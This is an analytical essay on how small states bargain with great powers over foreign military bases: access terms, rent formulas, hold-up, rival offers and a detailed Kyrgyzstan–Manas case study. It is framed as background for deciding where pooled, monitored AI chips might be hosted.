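# How Small States Bargain over Foreign Military Bases, and What It Implies for Hosting Pooled AI Chips

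## What a host sells when it grants a base

A foreign military base is a site on the territory of one state, the host, where another state, the tenant, stations or operates its armed forces. The United States has by far the largest network of these bases. *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman 2024), a report for the US Congress, counted at least 128 of them in at least 51 countries. The United States had the host government's consent everywhere except at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba and at the American sites in Syria.

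Since the Second World War, foreign military bases have generally required the host's consent. Before the war, the United States kept most of its few overseas bases in its own territories and dependencies, including Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines, where it needed no other government's permission. *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016), a RAND study of American basing from 1945 to 2014, describes the bargain that followed. The host gives up some authority over its territory by letting foreign troops stay there, and it receives security or compensation in return. The host remains sovereign, though, and can reopen the terms later. Many hosts were doing so by the mid-1950s, and the study counts 17 evictions of American forces by 2014.

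### The terms of an access agreement

An access agreement is the treaty or contract that lets a tenant use a site. Most American ones are executive agreements, which a president's administration concludes without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The terms vary widely, but the two sides have to settle where the tenant may go, what it may bring and do there, how long it may stay, and whose courts try its soldiers.

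A host can give its tenant nearly complete control over a site, allowing it to lease or own the land, decide who enters and start its own construction. The 2014 defence agreement between the United States and the Philippines gives the United States much less control. Kimura's Japanese-language history of the two countries' base negotiations, *米比軍事基地交渉の史的展開*, explains that American forces may build at "agreed locations" and rotate through them at the Philippine government's invitation, but may not stay permanently.

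Hosts also limit what the tenant may bring to the base and do there. Some cap the number of troops or aircraft, and some ban particular kinds of force. Others require the tenant to consult them, or get their approval, before using the base for a given operation. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh write that in the late 1950s France refused to have American nuclear weapons on its soil unless it had at least partial control of them, so the US Air Force moved three nuclear-capable fighter wings to West Germany and Britain.

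The length of the agreement and the notice needed to end it determine how soon the host can bargain again. If these terms are loosely worded, the tenant can lose a year it expected to have. The treaty covering the American bases in the Philippines ran until 1991, after which one year's notice would end it. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) column reported that President Corazon Aquino said the bases would have to go unless the two countries ratified a new pact by 16 September 1991. Some Filipinos held that Manila could give its notice before the treaty ran out, while the Pentagon thought it had until September 1992 to leave.

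A separate document, the status of forces agreement (SOFA), usually covers jurisdiction over the troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)*, these agreements set out how the host's laws apply to foreign personnel and what rights and privileges they have. They have no required form or length. The most common subject is which country may try a soldier accused of a crime, and hosts have varied widely in how much of that authority they give up. Afghanistan's agreement, in force from 2003, gave American defence personnel the legal status of an embassy's administrative and technical staff, which made them immune from Afghan criminal prosecution. After a US soldier allegedly attacked Afghan civilians in 2012, Afghan officials wanted to try him in Afghanistan, but the agreement ruled that out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US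 Soldiers Are Immune from Afghan Prosecution, CRS Says* (2012).

South Korea lets the US military try its own soldiers for offences committed on duty. Even this narrower concession led to widespread protests in 2002, after a US military court acquitted two soldiers whose armoured vehicle had killed two girls.

A host can also make foreign troops leave by cancelling the status of forces agreement (SOFA) that gives them legal standing. Niger's military government did this after the 2023 coup, and the United States had to leave two bases.

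### Rent and the rest of the compensation package

A host grants access in return for a compensation package, which is everything the tenant gives: rent, aid, loans, arms, debt relief and contracts for local firms. Rent covers only the use of the site and may be a small part of the package. In July 2006 the United States and Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, agreed on terms for keeping an American air base at Manas airport. *U.S. To Stay In Kyrgyz Military Base* (RFE/RL, 2006) quotes a senior Kyrgyz security official who put the rent at $20 million a year, eight times the earlier figure, within a package worth $150 million over the next year. He said the United States would also provide three helicopters.

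Either number can fairly be described as what the United States paid for Manas, though one is more than seven times the other. The governments' joint statement promised $150 million in "total assistance and compensation", subject to approval by Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Asia* (2006). CACI Analyst's *Kyrgyzstan, U.S. Reach New Base Agreement* (2006) pointed out at the time that the statement gave no figure for the lease.

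Published figures also differ in the period they cover and in whether they include loans. In October 1988 the United States and the Philippines signed a two-year deal for Subic Bay and Clark, then the largest American bases overseas. Time magazine reported $481 million a year in cash and direct assistance, plus $355 million in soft loans and financial guarantees. Country Studies' *Political Economy of United States Military Bases*, which draws on a Library of Congress profile of the Philippines, gives $962 million, which is the same annual sum over two years without the loans.

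The two accounts disagree more seriously about Manila's opening demand. Time puts it at $2.3 billion a year, while Country Studies gives $2.4 billion without stating a period. If the $2.4 billion covers both years, the Philippines asked for about two and a half times what it got in cash and direct aid, compared with nearly five times on Time's figure.

Neither total includes the bases' local spending. In the late 1980s the bases directly employed between 42,000 and 68,000 Filipinos and bought goods and services worth 6.0 to 8.3 billion pesos a year. A tenant that wants to look generous has good reason to count this spending, while a host asking for more money has good reason to leave it out.

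American officials called the Philippine money aid, while Filipinos called it rent. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh note that the US government does not admit to paying for basing rights and prefers to say that every overseas base defends against a common threat. The diplomat Richard Boucher followed this line when he spoke to reporters about Manas in August 2006. According to Scoop's *Remarks to the Press in the Kyrgyz Republic*, he said he did not want to look at the base in terms of one number, and spoke of aid, fuel purchases, landing fees, jobs and protection from terrorism.

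Part of the reason is presumably that both governments can defend a joint effort against an enemy more easily than a lease. Another part is constitutional, since an administration can sign an access agreement by itself but only Congress can appropriate the money. In 1979, Washington therefore promised the Philippines its "best effort" to obtain $500 million over five years, and in 1983 it promised the same effort for $900 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Restoring US credibility in the Philippines* describes the 1983 pledge as binding the administration to seek the money from Congress. Such a pledge is worth less to a host than a guarantee of payment, because Congress can refuse.

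The money then went out through ordinary aid programmes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Base-Rights Payments after the Cold War* (1993) identifies the main ones as Foreign Military Financing and the Economic Support Fund. Countries with base-rights arrangements received an average of about 10 percent of American foreign assistance each year from 1962 to 1992.

An openly stated price would also let other hosts compare terms, and a host that knows what its neighbour receives has a starting figure for its own talks. Cooley and Nexon (2013) argue in *The Empire Will Compensate You* that faster flows of information and links between anti-base movements make it harder for the United States to keep the terms of each bargain separate from the others.

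### Peacetime access and contingency access

In return, the tenant mainly gets peacetime access, the standing right to keep forces at a site and use it for routine work. A tenant with secure peacetime access can still fail to get contingency access, which is permission to use the site for a particular military operation.

Spain, for example, hosts American forces at Morón Air Base, but in 2026 it would not let the United States fly long-range bomber missions from there against Iran. In March it closed its airspace to American flights taking part in the operation (El Día, *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU*, 2026). Its defence minister, Margarita Robles, said in June that Spain would never support military action without backing in international law (ABC Color, *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval*, 2026). The basing arrangement stayed in place,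 and by August the United States was expanding Morón's capacity for B-52 bombers (Altman and Trevithick, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*, 2026).

Outright refusals like this have been uncommon. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that hosts granted 90 percent of formal American requests for contingency access between 1945 and 2013. The true rate of agreement is probably lower, because the United States may not ask when it expects a refusal. They also found that hosts with a large permanent American base were no more likely to agree. Offering money doesn't reliably secure access either. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States offered Turkey a $6 billion aid package for full military cooperation, but the Turkish parliament still rejected the use of its air bases for attacks (Yeo 2017, *The Politics of Overseas Military Bases*).

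### Why hosts agree

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh sort hosts by their main motive: payment, a shared threat, or a lasting consensus among the country's elite.

A transactional host grants access mainly for material benefits and has little sense of a shared threat. Because it gains mainly payment, it has good reason to emphasize the trouble the base causes and to prefer short agreements that need frequent renewal. Its government may even stir up public anger before talks. This can backfire if its leaders threaten eviction as a bluff and then have to carry it out. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh put Kyrgyzstan and Djibouti in this group and rate transactional hosts the least reliable for both kinds of access.

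When host and tenant fear the same enemy, the host wants the troops for its own protection and may help pay for them. South Korea contributed $5.8 billion in direct financial support to the American presence between 2016 and 2019, equal to about 43 percent of what the US Defense Department committed to it over the same years, according to US government auditors cited by Nicastro and Tilghman. Such access is fairly stable while the threat lasts, but it weakens when the host stops worrying about the enemy or the tenant wants the base for an unrelated war.

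In the third group, the original reason for the base has disappeared, but the country's politicians, officials and defence experts still believe the American presence serves their interests. Britain and Australia have been in this position since the end of the Cold War. Protests still happen in such countries, but a united elite can usually keep them from changing national policy.

A host can move between groups. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh class the Philippines as transactional until 1992 and as a partner against a shared threat from 2001. They rely on their reading of the history to sort hosts, partly because aid and arms sales go to all three kinds and partly because Washington does not admit what it pays for. Hindsight could influence the sorting, since a country that has already fought over the rent is easy to label transactional. The link between motive and reliability may therefore look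 stronger than it is.

### Small hosts, and why the question arises for AI

Spain, Turkey and South Korea help show how basing terms work, but they are not small in the sense used here. A small host has an economy, army and diplomatic service far weaker than the tenant's, and a location the tenant cannot easily replace. Kyrgyzstan, for example, was within reach of Afghanistan while the United States was fighting there. Djibouti sits at the southern entrance to the Red Sea, and Solomon Islands lies across the sea approaches to north-eastern Australia.

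A weak state in a useful location is exposed to pressure but has something to sell. Cooley and Nexon describe the American base network as a hub with unequal spokes, much like an empire, except that the United States rarely rules over host leaders. Even a very weak government can therefore refuse, stall or ask for more.

The same kind of state could matter in an agreement about artificial intelligence. Developing the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and some proposals for international agreements would gather chips from several countries in monitored facilities, so that each party could check how the others use them. Rivals that do not trust each other to house this pooled compute might settle on a third state, possibly a small one, and would then depend on its loyalty. Its government could turn inspectors away, cut off the electricity or let one party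 seize the chips, and an outside power might use money or threats to get it to do any of these.

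## How the price of access is set

The rent a tenant pays for a base depends mainly on each side's outside option, meaning what it would get from its next best choice if the talks failed. The tenant would have to operate from somewhere else, at greater cost or with worse results. The host would be free of the base and any trouble it causes. A short formula connects these outside options to the rent.

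### A formula for the rent

Suppose a site saves the tenant v a year compared with its next best alternative, and hosting the base costs the host c a year. The cost covers lost land, noise, crime and political trouble as well as money. An agreement is then worth v − c to the two sides together. If the host gets a share b of this gain, where b lies between 0 and 1, then

rent = c + b(v − c)

Rent here means the whole annual compensation package, not only the lease payment. Suppose a base is worth $60 million a year to the foreign power (v) and costs the host $10 million a year (c), and the host gets half of the gain (b = 0.5). The gain is $50 million, so the host receives $25 million on top of its $10 million in costs, for a rent of $35 million a year. All numbers in this example are hypothetical.

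A base can be very important to a tenant and still have a low v, because v depends on how good the alternatives are. Hateruma's *Conditions for U.S. Agreement on the Closure of Contested Overseas Bases* examines four American bases that hosts wanted closed: Torrejón in Spain, Clark and Subic Bay in the Philippines, and Futenma on the Japanese island of Okinawa. The United States valued all four highly but agreed to close them on condition that it secured an alternative able to meet the same threat. A tenant that prepares a second site in advance therefore lowers v and the rent, even if it never moves.

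The share b depends partly on which side can wait longer. A tenant fighting a war nearby values the base more and needs an answer quickly, so its host can expect a larger share of a larger gain. *Military Basing Abroad* (2011), a doctoral thesis, applied a formal bargaining model to American base deployments from 1898 to 2004, but used it to explain where bases go rather than what they cost. Nobody can observe b directly, and v and c are hard to measure, so the formula is more useful for predicting whether a price will rise or fall than its level.

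### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Once a tenant has an agreement, it usually builds runways, fuel tanks and barracks, most of which it cannot take with it if it leaves. Suppose these works raise its cost of leaving by $40 million a year. Staying is now worth $100 million a year to the tenant, the gain from agreement is $90 million, and the rent at the next renewal is $55 million. The host gets $20 million more without spending anything. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take away.

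A tenant will build less if it expects hold-up, where the host raises the rent once the works are finished. Suppose the works cost $25 million a year to finance and save the tenant $40 million a year. They are worth building at the old rent, but if the host then raises the rent by $20 million a year, the tenant is $5 million a year worse off than if it had built nothing. A tenant that expects this may use tents and prefabricated buildings instead, or insist on a long lease at a fixed rent before it starts work. If it does not build, the host loses too, because the tenant has no reason to pay the extra $20 million. Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt treat basing deals as incomplete contracts, which leave some terms to later bargaining, so even a long lease gives only partial protection.

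The economist Raymond Vernon described the same shift for multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a mine or an oilfield offers generous terms while the company can still go elsewhere. After the company has sunk its money, the government can raise taxes or add conditions, and the original terms become obsolete. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call Vernon's "obsolescing bargain" the best-known model of relations between such companies and host governments.

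Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why firms own some assets and contract for others, explained which investments carry this risk. He called an asset specific if it loses much of its value outside the use or relationship it was built for. A runway is more specific than a truck because it can't be moved to serve another customer. The more specific the asset, the stronger the case for owning the whole arrangement instead of relying on a contract.

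For a state, the equivalent of ownership is ruling the territory. After the Soviet Union broke up, many observers expected Russia to regain the installations it had lost to the new republics by ruling the territory again, according to *Imperial Wreckage*, a study of those sites. Russia instead leased bases, communications stations and harbour facilities from Georgia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and others. But in 2014 it annexed Crimea, where it had been renting a harbour for its Black Sea Fleet.

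The American record only partly fits the hold-up explanation. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh counted 38 occasions between 1950 and 2014 when the United States had to increase its compensation to keep access. In 18 of them, it also accepted tighter limits on its rights. But hold-up is not the only possible cause. They attribute the first wave of challenges, from 1954 to 1969, to the recovery of countries weakened by the Second World War and the independence of former colonies. Both changes made hosts better able to resist terms they had accepted when the United States was dominant. In the formula, this is a rise in b, which would raise the rent even if the tenant had built nothing.

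The price can also fall. After the Cold War the United States stopped paying very large sums for access, and challenges to its basing rights fell from 49 between 1970 and 1990 to eight in the following decade. A lower v would explain much of this, because the United States needed fewer sites once the Soviet Union was gone. But v was not the only thing that changed, since several of the most difficult hosts had also become stable democracies by then.

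### When a rival makes an offer

A rival is a third power that wants the tenant out or wants the site for itself. If a rival offers the host $50 million a year to evict the tenant, that offer is a denial payment, which is money paid to keep another power out whether or not the payer wants to use the site. A host that keeps the tenant gives up this $50 million on top of its $10 million in hosting costs, so its floor, the lowest rent it will accept, rises to $60 million. The tenant still values access at $100 million. The two sides split the remaining $40 million evenly, so the rent is $80 million.

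The rival has added $25 million a year to the tenant's bill without spending anything, since it pays only if the host accepts.

If the rival offers $100 million, the lowest rent the host will accept becomes $110 million. That is more than the base is worth to the tenant, so the two sides can't agree on a rent and the tenant loses the base.

| Situation | Value to the tenant ($ million a year) | Host's floor ($ million a year) | Rent ($ million a year) |
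|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| After the tenant builds | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Rival offers 50 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Rival offers 100 | 100 | 110 | No agreement |

A rival would have to offer more than $90 million to take the base from the tenant. Before the tenant built anything there, just over $50 million would have been enough. The construction lets the host demand more from the tenant, but it also makes the tenant harder to outbid, because the tenant will pay more to stay.

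Equal division above the new floor is one reasonable prediction. In another common version of bargaining theory, a rival's offer matters only if it beats what the host would get anyway, in which case the tenant only has to match it. The rent would then rise to $60 million instead of $80 million. The tenant loses the base at the same point in both versions.

Real bids are harder to interpret. In the late 1950s Morocco was in a financial crisis and was considering whether to keep the American bases that France had allowed before independence. The Soviet Union offered it a generous interest-free loan. The United States feared losing the bases and quickly granted a Moroccan request for military assistance. Morocco still demanded in December 1959 that the United States leave the air bases by 1963. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh find it unclear whether the Soviet loan influenced that decision, since the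 king was also under growing pressure to expel the Americans. Libya's payments to Malta had a clearer purpose. Muammar Qaddafi gave the island considerable financial support in exchange for keeping the United States and NATO out of its airfields and harbours.

In *Access Denied?*, Joyce and Blankenship (2021) warn that American access is especially vulnerable where it relies on material incentives, because another power can offer more. They have since tested how competition affects what the United States pays for access in Africa.

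### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats an offer as if the host had already received the money. But rivals often promise loans and investment spread over many years, and a host that evicts its current tenant before receiving them cannot be sure they will arrive. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a theoretical paper about sanctions, models a similar contest in which two opposed powers make simultaneous offers to a third state, and the power it chooses can then honour its offer or renege.

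A host in this position should discount a rival's offer by the risk that it won't be paid. If the host thinks a $100 million offer has an even chance of being paid, it should value the offer at $50 million, and the tenant can keep the base for $80 million. The offer would displace the tenant only if the chance of payment were above 90 percent. The host should also discount the tenant's promises, including American pledges that depend on Congress.

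Payment in advance protects the host, but the host can then take the rival's money and sell access to the tenant again, as Kyrgyzstan did in 2009. The rival could protect itself by paying in instalments for as long as the base stays closed. The host would then risk the payments stopping after it had given up a tenant that might not come back.

The formula also assumes that both sides know v and c. In practice, the host wants its costs to look high, and the tenant wants its alternatives to look good. If the host convinces the tenant that c is $30 million rather than $10 million, the rent after the works rises from $55 million to $65 million. But if both sides bluff, they may fail to agree even when some price would have suited both.

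This uncertainty may be one reason talks take so long. *The Sound of Silence* (Brown 2012) compiles data on 218 rounds of negotiation over American base rights between 1939 and 1971, and on 59 agreements. If the two sides had known each other's limits, they would have had little reason to meet so often.

Each bargain also affects the next one. A tenant that gives one host an extra $20 million may face the same demand from four others, which would bring the total cost to $100 million. It can therefore make sense to abandon a base whose rent is still below v. Secrecy reduces this risk, and Brown argues that leaders more often want to hide such talks from foreign governments than from domestic audiences. After secret negotiations in 1939 over naval bases in Trinidad, Bermuda and St Lucia, officials burned nearly all the records. Hosts also have reputations to protect, because a host that reopens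 every deal will find that its next tenant builds little and offers less.

The host is not a single party either. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh note that corrupt elites often keep the rent, which feeds public anger at the base. A ruler who takes the payments and suffers none of the noise or crime has a personal c near zero, and may sell access for less than would compensate the country. A rival can exploit this by aiming its offer at the ruler, who may accept much less than the country as a whole would. The public's grievances remain, and a later government may have to deal with them.

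### Weakness and domestic opposition as leverage

Under the formula, the rent does not depend on the host's size, and weakness may even help a host. Robert Keohane's "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971) examines weak states' influence over the United States. A great power that has convinced itself it needs an ally has trouble threatening to abandon it. The ally's government can warn that it will fall without more help, and the warning is believable because the government is weak. The tenant then risks losing a friendly government as well as the base.

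Small allies can also try to influence opinion inside the stronger state. In *Influencing the United States*, James updates Keohane's account and groups the tactics into bargaining, lobbying, and political and institutional bonding. Lobbying can be direct, indirect or through a diaspora. For a host, the obvious people to cultivate are the officers who use the base, since they have their own reasons to tell Washington that it is worth the money.

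A host's weakness can also lower the price, because a host that depends on its tenant for trade, aid or protection may lose these along with the base. If a break would cost the host $30 million a year in other aid, its floor falls from $10 million to −$20 million, and the rent after the works falls from $55 million to $40 million. The effect depends largely on whether the tenant would be willing to cut the aid.

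Opposition at home can strengthen a negotiator too. Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with parties, parliament and interest groups at home. He called the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary domestic support the win-set. A leader with a large win-set is easy to pressure into concessions, while one with a small win-set can say that he would gladly accept an offer but could never get it approved.

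After the tenant has built its facilities, any rent between $10 million and $100 million would leave both sides better off, and splitting the gain evenly would set the rent at $55 million. If the host's parliament will reject anything below $70 million, the range shrinks and its midpoint rises to $85 million. If parliament insists on $110 million, the base closes even though both governments wanted to keep it.

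Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader cannot deliver what he promised, as opposed to choosing to break his word. In the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands war, for example, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. A negotiator may pretend that a deliberate breach was involuntary, so when a host government reopens a basing deal and blames its parliament, the tenant often cannot tell whether the host had a choice.

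A tenant can use its own legislature in the same way. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. If Congress refused to pay more than $60 million for the base in the example, the even split would bring the rent back to $35 million.

A narrow bargaining range does not necessarily make failure more likely, though, because when both sides know the limits, they have little to argue about. A wide range gives each side a reason to hold out.

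### Shared threat and the first agreement

Price explains much less about why hosts let foreign forces in in the first place. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that a shared and growing threat was the most frequent reason for accepting an American peacetime presence. They criticise studies that portray basing mainly as a trade, because these usually start with negotiations held after a base exists. *Military Basing Abroad* also found that American allies and countries at war were more likely than others to host a base, which suggests that security matters. Powerful states were also more likely to be hosts, so the pattern may not hold for small ones.

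The formula can account for a shared threat if c can be negative. Suppose the tenant's presence gives the host protection worth $90 million a year and costs it $10 million, so that c is −$80 million. With the original v of $60 million, the rent is −$10 million, which means the host pays the tenant, much as South Korea contributes to the cost of American forces. A rival would have to offer more than $140 million a year to get the tenant out, compared with $50 million when the host saw no threat.

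Writing after the 2026 war with Iran, the political scientist Brian Blankenship also expects bases to last longer where hosts value the foreign presence itself (Blankenship, Preble and colleagues, *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*).

Price becomes more important at renegotiation. By then the tenant has built on the site, the host has a better idea of what the site is worth, and the original threat may have faded, which raises c. Joyce and Blankenship observe that ad hoc basing deals tend to be renegotiated often, usually to the host's advantage. Of the 49 challenges to American access that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh counted between 1970 and 1990, 34 came from authoritarian or democratizing states that hosted mainly for compensation. Five countries accounted for 33 of the 49, and three of these, Greece, Turkey and Portugal, pressed for better terms even though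 they belonged to NATO throughout.

A base can also endanger its host instead of protecting it. The war with Iran damaged American facilities in the Gulf, including the naval base in Bahrain. Blankenship thinks allies are more likely to hesitate over hosting because they fear American recklessness than because they doubt American protection. He expects the United States to have the most trouble keeping bases in the countries that depend on it least.

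## Outbidding a sitting tenant: Kyrgyzstan and the Manas air base

At a meeting in Moscow on 3 February 2009, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, the president of Kyrgyzstan, announced that he would close the American air base at Manas, and Russia promised his government a package worth about $2.3 billion. Kyrgyzstan collected $450 million of it that spring and then let the Americans stay at more than three times the old rent. The Americans left in 2014, after Russia made a second offer.

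### The base and its early price

The United States opened the base at the civilian airport outside Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, in December 2001, two months after it went to war in Afghanistan. It paid only $2 million a year in rent, plus $7,000 for each take-off. Much of the money the base brought in went to the ruling family, according to research by Alexander Cooley that the political scientist Daniel Nexon quotes in Duck of Minerva's *Manas* (2009). A son of President Askar Akayev partly owned the airport company that collected the rent. Two fuel firms with ties to the family received $119 million of the $207 million that the Pentagon spent on fuel during Akayev's rule.

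In 2003 Kyrgyzstan also let Russia open an air base at Kant, near Manas, becoming the first country to host American and Russian troops at the same time. NATO StratCom COE's *US Transit Center at Manas*, a case study of Russian economic leverage, describes Kant as mainly a symbolic counterweight, with up to 500 personnel.

Protesters drove Akayev from office in March 2005, and Bakiyev succeeded him. In July Uzbekistan ended its basing agreement with the United States, which moved some of the work to Manas. The base was now harder to replace, and its rent had mostly benefited Akayev's family. Bakiyev told Washington to pay $200 million a year, a hundred times the existing rent, or leave, according to *Mystery at Manas* (2010), a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform staff report on the base's fuel contracts.

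The agreement of July 2006 gave Bakiyev much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (2009) puts the new rent at $17.4 million a year and the wider package at $150 million. His government was disappointed that so little of the package came in cash and that Washington counted programmes such as the Peace Corps towards it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the $150 million would continue after the first year. In January 2009 General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region, said that the United States was providing about that much every year. The Congressional Research Service could find only about $96 million for 2008, of which $64 million was money the base had put into the local economy, including the rent, and the rest was ordinary foreign aid.

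In return, the United States got one of the main transit points for the war. More than 170,000 troops passed through Manas in 2008 on their way to or from Afghanistan. Tanker aircraft from the base flew 3,294 refuelling missions that year, about a fifth of the total over Afghanistan.

### The Russian offer of February 2009

Russia had been pressing Bakiyev to close the base since he came to power, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Bakiyev Pleases Moscow, Seeks to Oust U.S. Military Base*. In August 2007 President Vladimir Putin offered to invest up to $2 billion in Kyrgyzstan if the two governments could find good projects. By late 2008 the talks also covered a $300 million loan for the Kyrgyz budget, and some Russian and Kyrgyz media alleged that Bakiyev had agreed to close Manas in exchange.

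The package that Putin's successor, Dmitry Medvedev, announced in February had several parts:

- $1.7 billion for the Kambarata-1 dam and hydroelectric station
- $450 million in budget support, made up of a $150 million grant and the $300 million loan
- cancellation of a $180 million debt, in exchange for some Kyrgyz properties

This was about twice the annual state budget, which AsiaNews' *Kyrgyzstan to close US air base* put at roughly $1.1 billion. But only the $150 million grant was an outright gift. The dam money was credit that Russia would pay out between 2009 and 2013, and it came from the $2 billion Putin had already promised in 2007.

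The $300 million loan was also partly a gift, because it carried only 0.5 percent interest and Kyrgyzstan did not have to start repaying it until 2026. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those terms were worth at least $150 million to Kyrgyzstan.

Some experts immediately doubted that Russia would pay for the dam. Eurasianet's *Kyrgyzstan* pointed to neighbouring Tajikistan, where the Russian company Rusal had signed a $2 billion deal to complete the Rogun dam. The deal ended three years later with the dam unfinished.

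Most Russian and Kyrgyz officials denied that the aid depended on closing the base. Bakiyev gave other reasons, including poor American compensation, public opposition and the supposed end of counter-terrorism operations in Afghanistan. He also complained that an American serviceman had shot and killed a Kyrgyz truck driver at the base in December 2006, and that the United States had then moved the serviceman out of the country. However, Kyrgyzstan's ambassador in Washington reportedly acknowledged in March that the Russian money had influenced the decision.

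### The vote and the reversal

Parliament, which Bakiyev's party dominated, voted overwhelmingly on 19 February to close the base. He signed the law the next day. The agreement gave the United States six months from the notice to hand over the site, so its forces had to leave by late August. In April Bakiyev also cancelled the access agreements of eleven other countries with forces in the coalition.

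The notice came at a bad time for Washington, because President Barack Obama had just ordered up to 17,000 more troops to Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said Manas was important but "not irreplaceable", and that he would consider paying somewhat more. Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested flying the refuelling missions from Turkey or elsewhere in the Middle East, which would cost more.

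Erkin Bekbolotov, whose company Mina supplied the base with fuel, phoned the president's son Maksim Bakiyev soon after the Moscow announcement. He proposed that Kyrgyzstan keep the Americans, stop calling the site a military base and use the Russian pressure to charge them more. By Bekbolotov's account, Maksim replied that the government could accept about $35 million a year if American personnel also lost their diplomatic immunity and their right to carry weapons off the base. Bekbolotov emailed the Pentagon's fuel agency to ask for a meeting on 19 February, the day parliament voted.

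The two governments announced a new agreement in June. Manas became a "transit center" for troops and non-lethal cargo, with stricter conditions on American personnel. The rent rose to $60 million a year, $25 million more than Maksim had reportedly named. He may have lacked the authority to set a price, or the government may have asked for more once it had Russia's cash and could see how badly the Americans needed the base.

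The Kyrgyz foreign minister listed another $117 million in American funds alongside the rent. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had already appropriated this money or the administration had already requested it.

| Item | Amount ($ million) | Position before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rent | 60 | 17.4 already payable, 42.6 new |
| Airport infrastructure | 36 | Appropriated but unspent |
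| Air traffic control | 30 | Requested |
| Counter-narcotics | 21 | Appropriated or requested |
| Economic development | 20 | Appropriated or requested |
| Counter-terrorism | 10 | Appropriated or requested |

The new money was therefore $42.6 million a year, about a quarter of the $177 million headline total. Still, some of the other funds were at risk if the base closed. Petraeus told Congress in April that the United States would obviously not pay for the air traffic control system if it had to leave the base.

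Sources disagree on the date of the deal. The Congressional Research Service says the two sides signed on 22 June, while NATO StratCom COE dates the agreement to 13 May. If the earlier date is right, Bakiyev settled with the Americans about two weeks after the Russian loan arrived and didn't announce the deal for nearly six more weeks.

### Russia's money and its response

Russia paid the $150 million grant on 30 March 2009 and had transferred the $300 million loan by the end of April, according to Asia-Plus' *Russia transferred $300M concessional loan to Kyrgyzstan* (2009). The Americans did not have to leave until late August, so Kyrgyzstan had received both the grant and the loan while it could still change its mind. The money for the dam was the only large part of the offer that Russia could still withhold.

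By early 2010 Russia had frozen the rest of the package, as RFE/RL reported. Vitaly Skrinnik, a Russian diplomat in Bishkek, complained that the money was supposed to pay teachers, doctors and police, but that the government had placed it with a new development agency under Maksim Bakiyev, which was lending it at interest. The IMF's *Kyrgyz Republic* (2010) partly supports him, reporting that the assets of the country's Development Fund were largely Russian aid saved from 2009. But most of those assets were still there after the Bakiyev government fell, and the new government moved them into its own accounts.

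Maksim had also led a business delegation to China and reportedly discussed the Kambarata-1 dam there, although Russia had already pledged money for it. Modest Kolerov, a former Kremlin official, told RFE/RL that the visit outraged Moscow. He played down the American presence at Manas, but said relations had suffered because Bishkek appeared to be playing the two powers off against each other.

On 1 April 2010 Russia imposed a duty of $193.50 a ton on fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan, which bought more than 90 percent of its petroleum from Russia. The IMF estimated that the duty raised Kyrgyz fuel prices by about a third. Protesters overthrew Bakiyev on 7 April, after violence that killed 68 people.

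The duty probably added to public anger, but fuel had been more expensive for less than a week. The IMF attributes the protests to allegations of authoritarian rule and corruption, and to social policies that the government had adopted without proper consultation. It is also unclear whether Russia imposed the duty to punish Bakiyev for keeping the base. The head of the Kyrgyz oil traders' association gave a narrower explanation, that Russia had discovered that fuel it sold to Kyrgyzstan for civilian use was going to the American military.

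### The fuel contracts

Between July 2007 and August 2009 the Pentagon paid Mina $525.6 million for fuel at Manas, about fourteen times the rent over the same period.

Most of the fuel came from Russian refineries. Mina and its sister company, Red Star, believed that Russia banned exports of jet fuel for foreign military use. Their subcontractors therefore had the Kyrgyz civil aviation authorities certify that the fuel was for civilian aircraft. The companies' executives told congressional investigators that the Russians must have known the truth, because the volumes were several times what Kyrgyz civil aviation could use. After April 2010 Russia effectively stopped selling jet fuel to these subcontractors.

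So the United States relied on Russia for most of the fuel at a base that Russia wanted closed. A rival that supplies a base's fuel can raise the tenant's costs without paying the host.

After Bakiyev's fall, members of Kyrgyzstan's interim government accused the United States of using the fuel contracts to buy his support. Staff of the House committee investigated for eight months and found no credible evidence of a financial link between the companies and the Bakiyev family. But they did not trace every payment or interview the subcontractors' Kyrgyz employees, and Maksim Bakiyev refused to speak to them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Bakiyev’s About-Face on Manas Angers Russia* had reported in 2009 that a small circle close to the regime was profiting from the fuel supply and the rent.

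The case against the Akayev family is stronger, because the Pentagon's contract had directed its supplier to use two firms the family controlled. House committee staff criticised the Pentagon for asking few questions about any of these companies. As late as November 2010, the day after the Pentagon's fuel agency awarded Mina another contract, an official from the agency phoned the investigators to ask who owned the firm.

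The Kyrgyz state soon got a share of the business. PONARS Eurasia's *Manas Revisited* reported that a new state-owned company apparently became a subcontractor to Mina in January 2011.

### The closure in 2014 and the unbuilt dam

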